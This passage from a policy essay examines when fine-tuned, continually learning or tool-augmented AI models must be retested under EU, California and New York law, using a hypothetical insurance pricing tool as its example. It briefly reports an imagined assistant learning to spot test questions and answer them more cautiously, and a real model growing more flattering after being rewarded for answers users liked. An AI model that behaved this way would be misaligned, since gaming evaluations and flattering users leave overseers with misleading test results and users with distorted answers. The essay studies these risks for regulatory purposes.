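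Researchers are also looking for checks that read the weights or internal signals without putting questions to the model. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method by Fierro and Roger that compares the direction fine-tuning has moved the weights with a direction known to accompany misalignment. It could run during training, but so far the evidence comes only from models of about 7 billion parameters. Another approach tracks *features*, patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) identified existing features that shift during training until they respond to harmful instructions, and confirmed by intervening on them that they play a part in refusal. A regulator could one day ask whether those features still work after an update.

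*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict some of its alignment scores afterwards. None of these methods is ready to replace a behavioural test, but they look more promising as a nightly check to flag which of the firm's 200 adapters need proper examination.

### Systems that learn in service

The experiments above compare a finished version with its base. A system that keeps learning never reaches a finished version, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers how this affects testing. At present, a government institute tests a model and writes a report, and the company then releases the same model. With continual learning, the company still releases the tested version, but users soon encounter a different one.

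The essay follows an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. It might change in several ways without anyone attacking it. It might get better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. It might learn to refuse less because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason. It might also learn to recognise test questions by their formal style and answer them more cautiously, which would make later tests misleading as well as out of date.

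These are thought experiments, and the essay contains no measurements. The account of refusals is the easiest to believe because ordinary training already creates the same pressure. GPT-4o, for example, became more flattering after OpenAI began rewarding answers that users liked. If the model also learns from the test questions, frequent testing may teach it to pass the test rather than to be safe. The insurance firm could avoid this fairly easily by keeping its test applicants out of the nightly training data, but it would be harder to avoid with a general assistant that learns from every conversation.

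The essay suggests four responses and says that none is fully developed:

- a limit on how far a model may drift from its tested state, with an automatic retest if it goes further
- detailed logs of what the model learned in service
- a design that separates stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from parts that keep learning
- continuous certification, with regulators able to see the model's behaviour in real time

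A drift limit needs a measure of how far the model has changed, and the fine-tuning studies show that choosing one is hard. The distance between the old and new weights is easy to compute but is a poor guide to how behaviour has changed. Behaviour can be compared directly, but the result depends on the test and the judge, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues got different results from different tests and judges.

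In models built as they are now, it may not be possible to freeze safety behaviour while everything else changes. Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five open-weight models for directions in the weights that carry only safety. They found safety highly entangled with the parts responsible for general learning. A model designed for the purpose might allow the separation. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) addresses the problem through training, treating the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting and adapting methods from continual learning to reduce it.

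Pacchiardi and colleagues think a learning system should ideally be tested after every update, but they consider this infeasible when updates are frequent and differ from user to user. They would instead test *trajectories*, the paths a system's behaviour may take as it learns. Before release, testers would give copies of the system different experiences in a simulated environment and record how each copy ends up behaving. After release, monitors would try to forecast how each deployed copy's behaviour will change.

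For the insurance tool, the firm could put copies of an adapter through a simulated year of corrections from underwriters, some careful, some careless and some prejudiced against certain applicants. The test report would describe a range of likely outcomes and how often each occurred, so the first nightly update wouldn't make it obsolete. The test's weakness is that the simulation has to resemble real use. The tool's suggestions also influence which prices underwriters accept, and those decisions become the next night's training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that such feedback loops may make forecasting very difficult, and they recommend trying the method now on systems that learn only through stored memory.

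### More capability from the same weights

Goemans and colleagues argue that safety tests can also go out of date even when the weights stay the same. They call the cause *non-model gains*, improvements in capability that don't come from a better base model, and they describe three main kinds.

| Where the gain comes from | Example | Can the developer test for it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference: more computation spent on each answer | With a new technique of this kind, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed on a par with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model | Partly, but thorough tests cost a lot |
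| Systems: tools, elaborate prompts and several agents working together | Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model linked to a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability | Only for set-ups the developer thinks to try |
| Assets: restricted data, expertise or equipment | A government combines a model with its own classified list of software flaws | Hardly, unless the owner of the asset cooperates |

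These gains tend to be cheap compared with training a new model. Once someone has worked out how to connect a model to the right tools, others can copy the design freely. The gains also combine. For example, an agent that looks for software flaws benefits from both better tools and more computation. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They acknowledge that most products built on large models add nothing that need concern a regulator of dangerous capabilities.

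The argument weakens the case for testing only before release, since a developer can't try every tool and dataset that its customers will. It also weakens training compute as a proxy for capability. Ansari illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts and reasons at length. (The figures are illustrative, not measured.)

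One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Better tools help a strong model much more than a weak one, and many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If this objection is right, a regulator that wants to prevent the worst outcomes should keep focusing on the few companies that build such models.

Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, including that frontier models may well set the upper limit of capability. But they reply that as widely available models improve and people learn to get more out of them, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems remain in few hands. They want other kinds of regulation to complement rules on models, not replace them, even though most of them work at Google DeepMind, which those rules regulate.

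The reply seems right but limited, and there is a simpler one. Even if the base model does set a limit, a test before release measures only how far the testers got with the tools, time and computing power they had. When someone later gets further with the same weights, it shows that the test underestimated the limit.

This affects what should prompt a new test. Suppose the insurance firm leaves an adapter unchanged for a month but connects the tool to a database of applicants' pharmacy purchases. The tool could now infer illnesses that applicants never disclosed and set their premiums accordingly. A duty to retest after retraining would not apply to this change, just as it would not have applied to Grok's faulty instructions.

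## When does a modified model count as a new model in law?

To require that a changed model be retested, a law must identify the model and the party responsible for it. If the insurance firm's adapters turn the base into a new model, the firm may have to document or assess that model. Otherwise, any duties attached to the model stay with the company that trained the base, which may not know the firm exists.

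The EU AI Act does not define when a modified model becomes a new one. In practice, the answer comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and it follows the guidelines when it does so.

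### One model from pre-training onwards

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes the model carries *systemic risk*, meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

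A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which builds general abilities from a large amount of data. Anything the original provider, or another company acting on its behalf, does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers constantly distil, compress and merge their models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

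On this reading, the five major updates to GPT-4o all produced the same model.

The Commission's AI Office first consulted on draft guidelines, which Hacker and Holweg analyse in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. Under that draft, a provider would have created a new model if it retrained its own model with more than a third of the original training compute. The final guidelines have no such threshold.

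A provider's duties therefore continue after release. It must keep the technical documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy to later training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It must also keep a running total of training operations, because a model that starts below 10^25 can pass that figure through later training, and the provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

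The broad reading also affects compliance deadlines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies that deadline throughout such a model's lifecycle. A company could therefore retrain an old model so heavily in 2026 that it behaves quite differently, and still keep the 2027 deadline.

### When another company becomes the provider

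The rules differ for a downstream modifier such as the insurance software firm, which becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its *General FAQ* says this happens only in "exceptional circumstances".

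The threshold is a fraction because a fixed number would treat large and small models differently. For many language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a large model on a given text therefore takes more computing than training a small one on the same text. If a modifier retrains the whole model, P is the same before and after and cancels out. The threshold then comes to a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

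The amount of new training data needed to reach the threshold depends on how much data the original model was trained on. The guidelines' annex lists one language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, and another with 1.7 billion trained on 36 trillion. A modifier would have to train the first model on about 6 trillion more tokens to become the provider of a new version, and the second on about 12 trillion. It is hard to see why the second model should need twice as much new data before a change counts as significant.

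Sometimes a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original took and has no way to estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a fixed number:

- If the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on limited duties. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The guidelines make an exception that the *General FAQ* does not make clear. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

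A firm can also become a model's provider without training anything. This happens if the developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where others may distribute and use the model, and the firm builds it into a product for the EU anyway. So the insurance firm should read the base model's licence before calculating anything.

### How far the insurance firm is from the threshold

Suppose the developer trained the 70-billion-parameter base model on 15 trillion tokens. Each night, the firm trains each of its 200 adapters on one million tokens of corrections.

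| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threshold | One third of that | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| One adapter, one night | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^6 | 4.2 × 10^17 |
| All 200 adapters, one night | 200 × 4.2 × 10^17 | 8.4 × 10^19 |
| Nights to reach the threshold | 2.1 × 10^24 ÷ 8.4 × 10^19 | 25,000 |

It would take 25,000 nights, or about 68 years, even if the work on all 200 adapters counts together. A single adapter would need more than 13,000 years.

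The formula overstates the work because it assumes that the computer calculates an adjustment for every weight. When the firm trains an adapter, the base weights stay fixed, so the computer skips about a third of the operations. The true figure for all 200 adapters is therefore closer to a century. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 per cent, and this example does not need that much precision.

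The result depends on what the base model's developer has disclosed. If the firm couldn't find out or estimate the original compute, it would have to use the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 operations, because the base model is below 10^25 and so isn't presumed to carry systemic risk. At 8.4 × 10^19 operations a night, the 200 adapters would reach that threshold in about 13 months, instead of the 68 years it would take if the original compute were known. In practice, the firm could probably estimate the compute, because it can read the parameter count from the files it downloaded and make a fair guess at the number of training tokens.

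Even if the firm crossed the threshold and became the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, no rule on models would make it check whether the adapters treat applicants unfairly. It would have to document its training, any testing it had done and the source of its data, but the Act requires a safety evaluation of the model itself only when the model carries systemic risk. The base model's developer has no duty to check the adapters either, and it is exempt even from most of the documentation if it released the weights under a genuinely free and open licence. Any duty to test the pricing tool has to come from the rules on high-risk systems.

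### What the original provider has to reassess

Providers of the most advanced models have much more to do, and many of the details are in a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only models with systemic risk and makes evaluation part of their whole lifecycle.

A company that signs the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a Model Report before release, setting out the risks it found, how it tested for them and what it did about them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company must update the report as risks evolve. It must do so when it has reason to believe its earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further post-training, access to new tools or more computation for each answer can provide such a reason.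 If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

Requiring a company to update its report after an important change works better than a rule about weights alone, because it also covers the capability gains that Goemans and colleagues describe, which come from better tools around an unchanged model. Its weakness is that the company decides whether a change is important enough. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have a subtle effect, and a company with the same expectation today might see no reason to update its report.

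For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. A company that releases a slightly different version every few hours may never make a single change that requires a new assessment, but after six months it must still consider the combined effect of its changes.

A provider that declines to sign can show that it complies in some other way. It may then receive more requests for information, including about modifications made over the model's life.

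### Enforcement since August 2026

The one-third rule had not changed by May 2026, when the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a shorter policy page, also applied provider duties to modifiers only when their modifications were significant.

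Enforcement has changed. The law firm Sorainen reports that on 20 July 2026 the European Commission adopted detailed rules on how it will conduct proceedings and evaluate general-purpose models. The AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw a model from the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

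The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria and to have drafted their documents. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this account comes from the providers' side.

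### The same change by different companies

Under the guidelines, the legal effect of a change depends on who makes it. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have accounted for 40 per cent of all the computing behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which would equal two thirds of the computing used before post-training. Because OpenAI did this to its own model, the result would belong to the same model's lifecycle. Another company that did the same to a downloaded model would be well over the one-third threshold and would become the provider of a new model.

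For small changes, however, the original developer can have more duties than an outside firm. A developer that lightly fine-tunes its own systemic-risk model has to keep its documents current and consider whether the risk has changed. An outside firm can do the same fine-tuning on the same weights and have no duties under the rules on models.

One reason to treat original providers and outside modifiers differently is that the original provider already has the documents, the earlier test results and a continuing duty to assess the model, so calling each of its versions new would mostly add paperwork. An outside modifier has no such duties until a rule creates them. The European Commission also reasons that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how the risk will change after a very large modification. This seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones,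 but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that nobody can reliably predict those effects from the base model alone.

When a customer orders fine-tuning through a provider's service, it isn't always obvious which of them modified the model. The Commission would decide each case separately, and a footnote in the guidelines lists control over the weights as an important factor. The provider has that control here, which suggests that it is the modifier and that a private version for one customer would probably belong to the original model's lifecycle. If the customer downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them on the same data itself, the customer would be the modifier.

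Distillation is harder to classify. The guidelines count the computing used to produce the original model's answers, unless the data is public, but not the computing used to train the original model. A small model might therefore gain much of a very capable model's ability while staying under every threshold. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat the result as a new model, and would presume that it is as general and capable as the model it imitates unless evidence shows otherwise.

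### Do small updates add up?

The guidelines refer to the training compute "used for the modification", in the singular. This suits a firm that fine-tunes a model once and ships it. The insurance firm will have run 73,000 training jobs by the end of its first year, and the text leaves room for at least three ways of counting them:

- Each nightly job is a separate modification. The firm then never comes anywhere near the threshold.
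- All the training of one adapter is one modification. Each insurer's version has its own total, which takes thousands of years to reach the threshold.
- All the firm's work on the base model is one modification, which gives the 68 years.

The second reading fits best with treating an adapter and its base as one model, since tonight's weights still contain last night's training but not another insurer's. The first reading would be easy to abuse, because a company could split any large training job into small ones. The choice makes no practical difference for this firm, but it would matter to a company that trains continuously on the reactions of millions of users, as Cursor does with models built on downloaded weights.

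Live training also complicates the count of training computing. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data for training. In Cursor's method, the model's answers to paying users also serve as training material. It is unclear whether the computing behind those answers counts as training or as ordinary service. For a popular product, answering users may take much more computing than training does.

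Modifications can also add up across companies. Suppose three firms work on a model one after another, and each adds 30 per cent of the computing that went into the version it received. None of them crosses the threshold, but the final model has been trained with about 2.2 times as much computing as the first.

According to Hacker and Holweg, the consultation draft would also have made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if its training took the combined total past 10^25 operations for the first time. They approved because this would have stopped companies from avoiding the strictest duties by dividing the work. The final rules for modifiers omit this provision. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another firm added 2 × 10^24, the total would be above 10^25. But the second firm would have added 22 per cent of the original compute, so it wouldn't become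 a provider under the one-third indicator, and the first firm's own training would be below the 10^25 threshold.

### Adding a review of consequences

A compute threshold measures how much computation went into a change, but a little fine-tuning can sometimes alter a model's behaviour substantially. Hacker and Holweg therefore reject the assumption that training on a small dataset is a minor modification. Their example is an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original providers have duties, nobody has to assess the result, because the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning and a hateful chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act.

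The strictest of three ways to draw the line would treat every fine-tuning job as a substantial modification until thorough tests showed that the risks hadn't materially changed. This accounts for the unpredictability of fine-tuning, but many small firms couldn't afford the tests. The least strict, the AI Office's compute threshold, is cheap to apply and predictable, but it misses modifications that use little compute and have large effects.

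They propose their own test, *compute and consequence scanning*, under which a modifier becomes a provider if it crosses the one-third threshold or if a structured review finds that its change creates a major risk. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect each failure could be.

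For the insurance tool, the review might start with the risk that an adapter learns to overcharge applicants from certain backgrounds because past underwriters did. The harm would be serious and quite likely, and hard to notice if average pricing stayed accurate. Hacker and Holweg class fine-tuning on biased data as a substantial modification, however little computing it takes. They take the same view of most training on human feedback, which fairly describes the nightly corrections. Under their test, the firm would probably be a provider from the first night of corrections.

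A significant change in any risk covered by the Act would trigger the ordinary duties of a model provider, but the strictest duties would apply only if the change concerned systemic risk. A modification that made the model better in several respects and worse in one could still count as minor, as long as the improvements were the ones most relevant to the model's purpose.

The test also covers changes that involve no training. Hacker and Holweg would usually treat a new system prompt or retrieval database as minor, but they make exceptions for a prompt that tells the model to produce hate speech and for a database of documents from a nuclear oversight agency. The test would therefore apply to some changes that rules about weights don't cover.

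The combined test would take more work to apply than the Commission's bright-line threshold. To apply the threshold, the insurance firm needs one calculation, which an engineer could do in a few minutes and a regulator could check. Under the combined test, everyone who customises a general-purpose model would need to carry out and document a review, even if most concluded that nothing important had changed. Two careful firms might also disagree about what counts as a major risk, and neither would know whether it was a provider until someone challenged its judgement.

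The incentives are a bigger problem, because the firm carries out its own review and takes on new legal duties if it finds a major risk. Hacker and Holweg advise companies to arrange their affairs to avoid becoming providers, and a company that follows this advice has good reason not to look very hard for such risks.

A review would also miss some risks. It works for those that someone can anticipate, such as biased data, but a reviewer of Betley and colleagues' training data would probably not have predicted the emergent misalignment. Finding that kind of change takes testing, which the lighter review is meant to avoid.

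Even so, the case for adding some review seems strong. The Commission expected few modifications to meet its bright-line criterion and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". A rule that almost nobody triggers is easy to comply with, but it gives regulators almost no information about modified models.

A written review would be most useful if a bad result didn't make the firm a full provider. Hacker and Holweg propose a similar reform. Firms that make substantial modifications would assess the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Firms that make minor ones would only have to keep a record of their review, and small businesses could use templates. Firms would also have less incentive to overlook problems.

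The Commission might not need a new law to move in this direction. Its underlying test is already whether a modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or risk, and the compute figure is only an indicator. When it defines general-purpose models, it explicitly allows exceptions above and below the compute threshold. It could allow similar exceptions for modifications, although Hacker and Holweg would prefer a binding act.

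### California and New York

The two main American state laws on advanced models use much higher thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

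The law requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but these large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a change is big enough to require a new report.

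| | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| When an outside modifier is covered | It uses more than a third of the original's compute | It uses more than 10^26 operations itself |
| Does the original developer's later training count? | Yes, towards 10^25 | Yes, towards 10^26 |
| What a large change by the original developer creates | A new stage of the same model | A substantially modified version, with a new report |
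| Who decides whether its change is large enough | Mostly the developer, under the Code of Practice | The developer, using criteria it has published |

California's approach partly addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to disclosure rules for each new model. The developer decides what counts as new, and the public can see the criteria. A company that updates its model every few hours could promise a new report whenever its scores on certain dangerous tasks rose by a set amount. That would be more informative than counting operations. The company could also choose criteria so loose that it rarely had to report. The law doesn't set a minimum, so its effect depends largely on whether outsiders read the frameworks and object to weak ones.

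Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed that June also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's text, including the provisions on later training and substantially modified versions.

Neither law would affect the insurance tool. Its base model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold, and the firm's adapters would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. Both states were trying to regulate a handful of companies, and their thresholds do that, but they don't cover the many smaller models that other firms adapt.

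### As many models as users

All these rules depend on a regulator or a company being able to list the models in question. That would be difficult if, as Wilf-Townsend predicts, continual learning produces at least as many models as users. A provider with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in the spring of 2025, would be running 500 million sets of weights, or at least 500 million adapters, each slightly different.

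Under the Commission's broad reading, all the users' versions count as one model in law. The provider controls the weights and does the training, so each version belongs to the lifecycle of the model it started from. The provider therefore doesn't need 500 million sets of documents, but its duty to assess the model continuously covers 500 million versions that behave differently. Testing one version may reveal little about the rest, so the provider would have to test a sample or the learning process itself, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest.

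In California, the phrase "substantially modified version" would be difficult to apply to models that change separately for each user. Most users' versions might change only slightly, but a few might change enough to need a report, perhaps because their users spent months teaching them about computer intrusion. A developer could not publish a separate report for each of these, and the reports would reveal something about the users. The developer would probably describe the range of versions instead, although the law asks for a report on a particular one.

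If people ran learning models on their own computers, they would control the weights. Each user would be a downstream modifier far below the one-third threshold, and most would never put their version on the market. The original provider would still have duties for the model it released, but the rules on models would not require anyone to examine the users' modified copies.

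## When must a changing system be assessed again?

The EU's rules on general-purpose models hardly affect the insurance firm, however often it retrains its 200 adapters. But the rules on high-risk systems apply to its pricing tool, and they include a test for when a change requires a new assessment. The test depends on the purpose the provider sells the system for and on whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and it doesn't mention weights.

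### From a declared purpose to a new assessment

The firm starts by declaring the tool's intended purpose in its technical documentation and instructions for customers. It might declare that the tool suggests premiums for individual life insurance to trained underwriters, who make the final decision. This purpose makes the tool high-risk and determines what the firm's tests must cover.

Before launch, the firm must carry out the conformity assessment to show that the tool meets requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For insurance pricing, the firm can do this without an outside assessor.

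Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning in service to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The insurance tool carries this risk because its suggestions influence the accepted prices it later trains on.

*Article 72* requires the provider to have a plan for monitoring the system after launch. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies. Where relevant, the monitoring includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems.

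*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where an update to one AI system affects another. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the paper's series.) One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarms may then become less reliable, because the second provider tested them with the old estimates. The first update was planned and probably doesn't require a new assessment, and the second provider hasn't changed the alarm system.

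Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 25(1)(b), an outside party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk.

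CERRE points to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a manufacturer reassessing a changed product need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. This guidance is harder to apply to a retrained model than to a machine with a new motor, because a provider can't safely assume that retraining has affected only the skill it was meant to improve. After Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, its answers to ordinary questions changed too.

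### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, postponed most of these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring and insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. That standard covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation.

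The postponement covers the sections on classification, requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, but not the article on monitoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for monitoring AI in regulated products. The earlier date probably has little practical effect, since providers would be monitoring compliance with requirements that don't apply until 2028.

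The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if their designs do not change. If the insurance firm launched its system in November 2027, it could argue that nightly retraining by the same method does not change the design.

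A recital in the original Act treats significant changes as equivalent to substantial modifications. This doesn't settle the question, because the definition of a substantial modification refers to an initial conformity assessment, which an older system may never have had.

Guidance is late as well. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, but *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that they only cover which systems are high-risk. CERRE found in June that the guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation. The Commission also plans guidelines on monitoring. It was supposed to set a template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, but its Digital Omnibus proposal would have dropped the template. Firms preparing for December 2027 therefore have to work mainly from the wording of the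 Act.

### A test that doesn't depend on the weights

Under the Act's test, an update needs no new assessment if it leaves the tool compliant and its purpose the same. The insurance firm can retrain every night and still have a definite standard to compare each version with. If every change in the weights required a new assessment, the firm would need as many as 73,000 in its first year.

The test also applies to changes that involve no training. If the firm connects the tool to a database of pharmacy purchases, the weights stay the same, but the tool may no longer meet the requirements on data and accuracy. CERRE works through a similar range of changes for a hiring tool that a retailer bought to rank applicants for entry-level jobs:

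| Change to the hiring tool | Does it change the weights? | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess staff for promotion, using performance reviews and a new video-analysis feature | Not necessarily | Probably, unless the initial assessment anticipated it |
| Retrain on the past year's applications | Yes | Unclear, because results may shift between demographic groups |
| Adjust the scoring and lower the cut-off for the shortlist | No | Unclear, although the risks may change |
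| Use the tool for all the retailer's vacancies | No | Unclear, because it affects more people |
| Replace the underlying model with a newer one | Yes | Depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated it |

The test can fairly be criticized for giving so many unclear answers. A firm can see immediately whether it has changed the weights, but it has to test the system to know whether the change has affected compliance. The fine-tuning studies suggest that the firm can't tell this from the training data or the size of the update. So although the Act doesn't make the firm repeat the full assessment, the firm still has to keep checking the system. It will notice a substantial modification only if its monitoring is good enough.

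The Act's wording is also inconsistent. Article 3(23) covers a change if compliance "is affected" as a result, while Recital 128 refers to a change that "may affect" compliance. Almost any retraining may affect compliance, so under the recital's wording every unplanned nightly update could require a new assessment. The article's wording is more workable and should prevail because it is the binding text, but it lets a firm wait for evidence of a problem. The Commission's guidelines could specify how much testing a firm must do before it concludes that compliance is unaffected.

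Unfair pricing, like a loss of refusals, could grow too slowly to show up when each version is compared with the previous night's. The Act's definition supports comparing each version with the one initially assessed, which would reveal the change. If the tool had drifted past a limit set in that initial assessment, a new assessment wouldn't help, because the tool would fail it. The firm would have to restore an earlier adapter or train a better one.

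### The same system over time, and the same system elsewhere

These rules assume that someone can tell whether a changed system is still the same system. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) separates this into two questions. *Diachronic identity* concerns whether an updated version is still the system that the provider assessed. *Synchronic identity* concerns whether two versions in service at the same time count as the same system. The Act has a rule for the first question but not the second.

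Ferrario illustrates the first with a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease starts to affect mainly older people, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups and a feature that explains a result by describing what would have changed it, such as a different age or a lower severity score. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make their own changes without the provider's supervision.

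Clinicians then find that the explanations have become circular and no longer help them talk to patients' families. The provider replies that accuracy is stable and the system is still the same. Many clinicians disagree and want a full new assessment.

The provider's argument is weak under the Act because accuracy is only one of its requirements. The changes also affect fairness and the information available to clinicians, so they would probably count as a substantial modification unless the provider had planned and assessed them in advance.

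Ferrario reaches a similar result using a theory from the philosophy of artefacts. On one traditional view, an object remains the same only if it keeps the same parts, which would make the insurance tool a new system every morning. Ferrario instead compares three things:

- the function the system is designed to perform
- its *trustworthiness profile*, meaning the commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability
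- its *trustworthiness level*, meaning how well it currently meets those commitments

A system remains the same over time if all three match. Requiring an exact match would be too strict because scores vary a little from day to day, so Ferrario suggests dividing the level into a few broad steps, like the star ratings for car safety. A change within a step would need no action, but a fall to a lower step would prompt a new assessment.

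The steps are practical, but the combined score is risky because an insurer's adapter could become more accurate and less fair while staying on the same step. The Act's requirements apply separately, so accuracy can't make up for discrimination. A regulator could use the steps and set a separate minimum for fairness.

### Do results carry over between the 200 adapters?

In Ferrario's triage case, the provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If the explanations have failed at one of them, someone has to decide whether the other eleven have the same problem.

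The Act largely leaves such comparisons to existing product laws. EU law on medical devices, for example, lets a manufacturer rely on clinical data from another device if it can show that the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent. But no such product law covers a stand-alone pricing tool. Ferrario proposes treating two systems as the same if they have the same intended purpose and trustworthiness profile when assessed, and the same trustworthiness level at the time of the comparison.

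The 200 adapters would usually pass the first two checks, because the firm sells them for one purpose and can hold them all to the same standards. An adapter for an insurer that covers only people over 60 might need different tests, however. The third check requires a current measurement of each adapter, so the firm would have to test two adapters to prove that a test of one also applies to the other, and it would save little testing by reusing the result.

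Testing a sample doesn't fully solve this. Suppose 26 of the 200 adapters treat some applicants unfairly. If the firm tests 20 adapters chosen at random, it has about a 5 per cent chance of missing all 26.

Using one test of sameness for both good results and faults could also give firms an excuse to limit recalls. Under Ferrario's checklist, people can reuse tests, documents and corrective actions when two systems count as the same. If one adapter were found to be unfair, a firm could argue that the other 199 had different scores, so they weren't the same system and didn't need to be recalled.

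It would be safer to treat good and bad results differently. If the firm wrongly assumes that a good result carries over, applicants may pay unfair premiums. If it wrongly assumes that a fault carries over, it only runs some unnecessary tests. For the insurance tool, that would mean:

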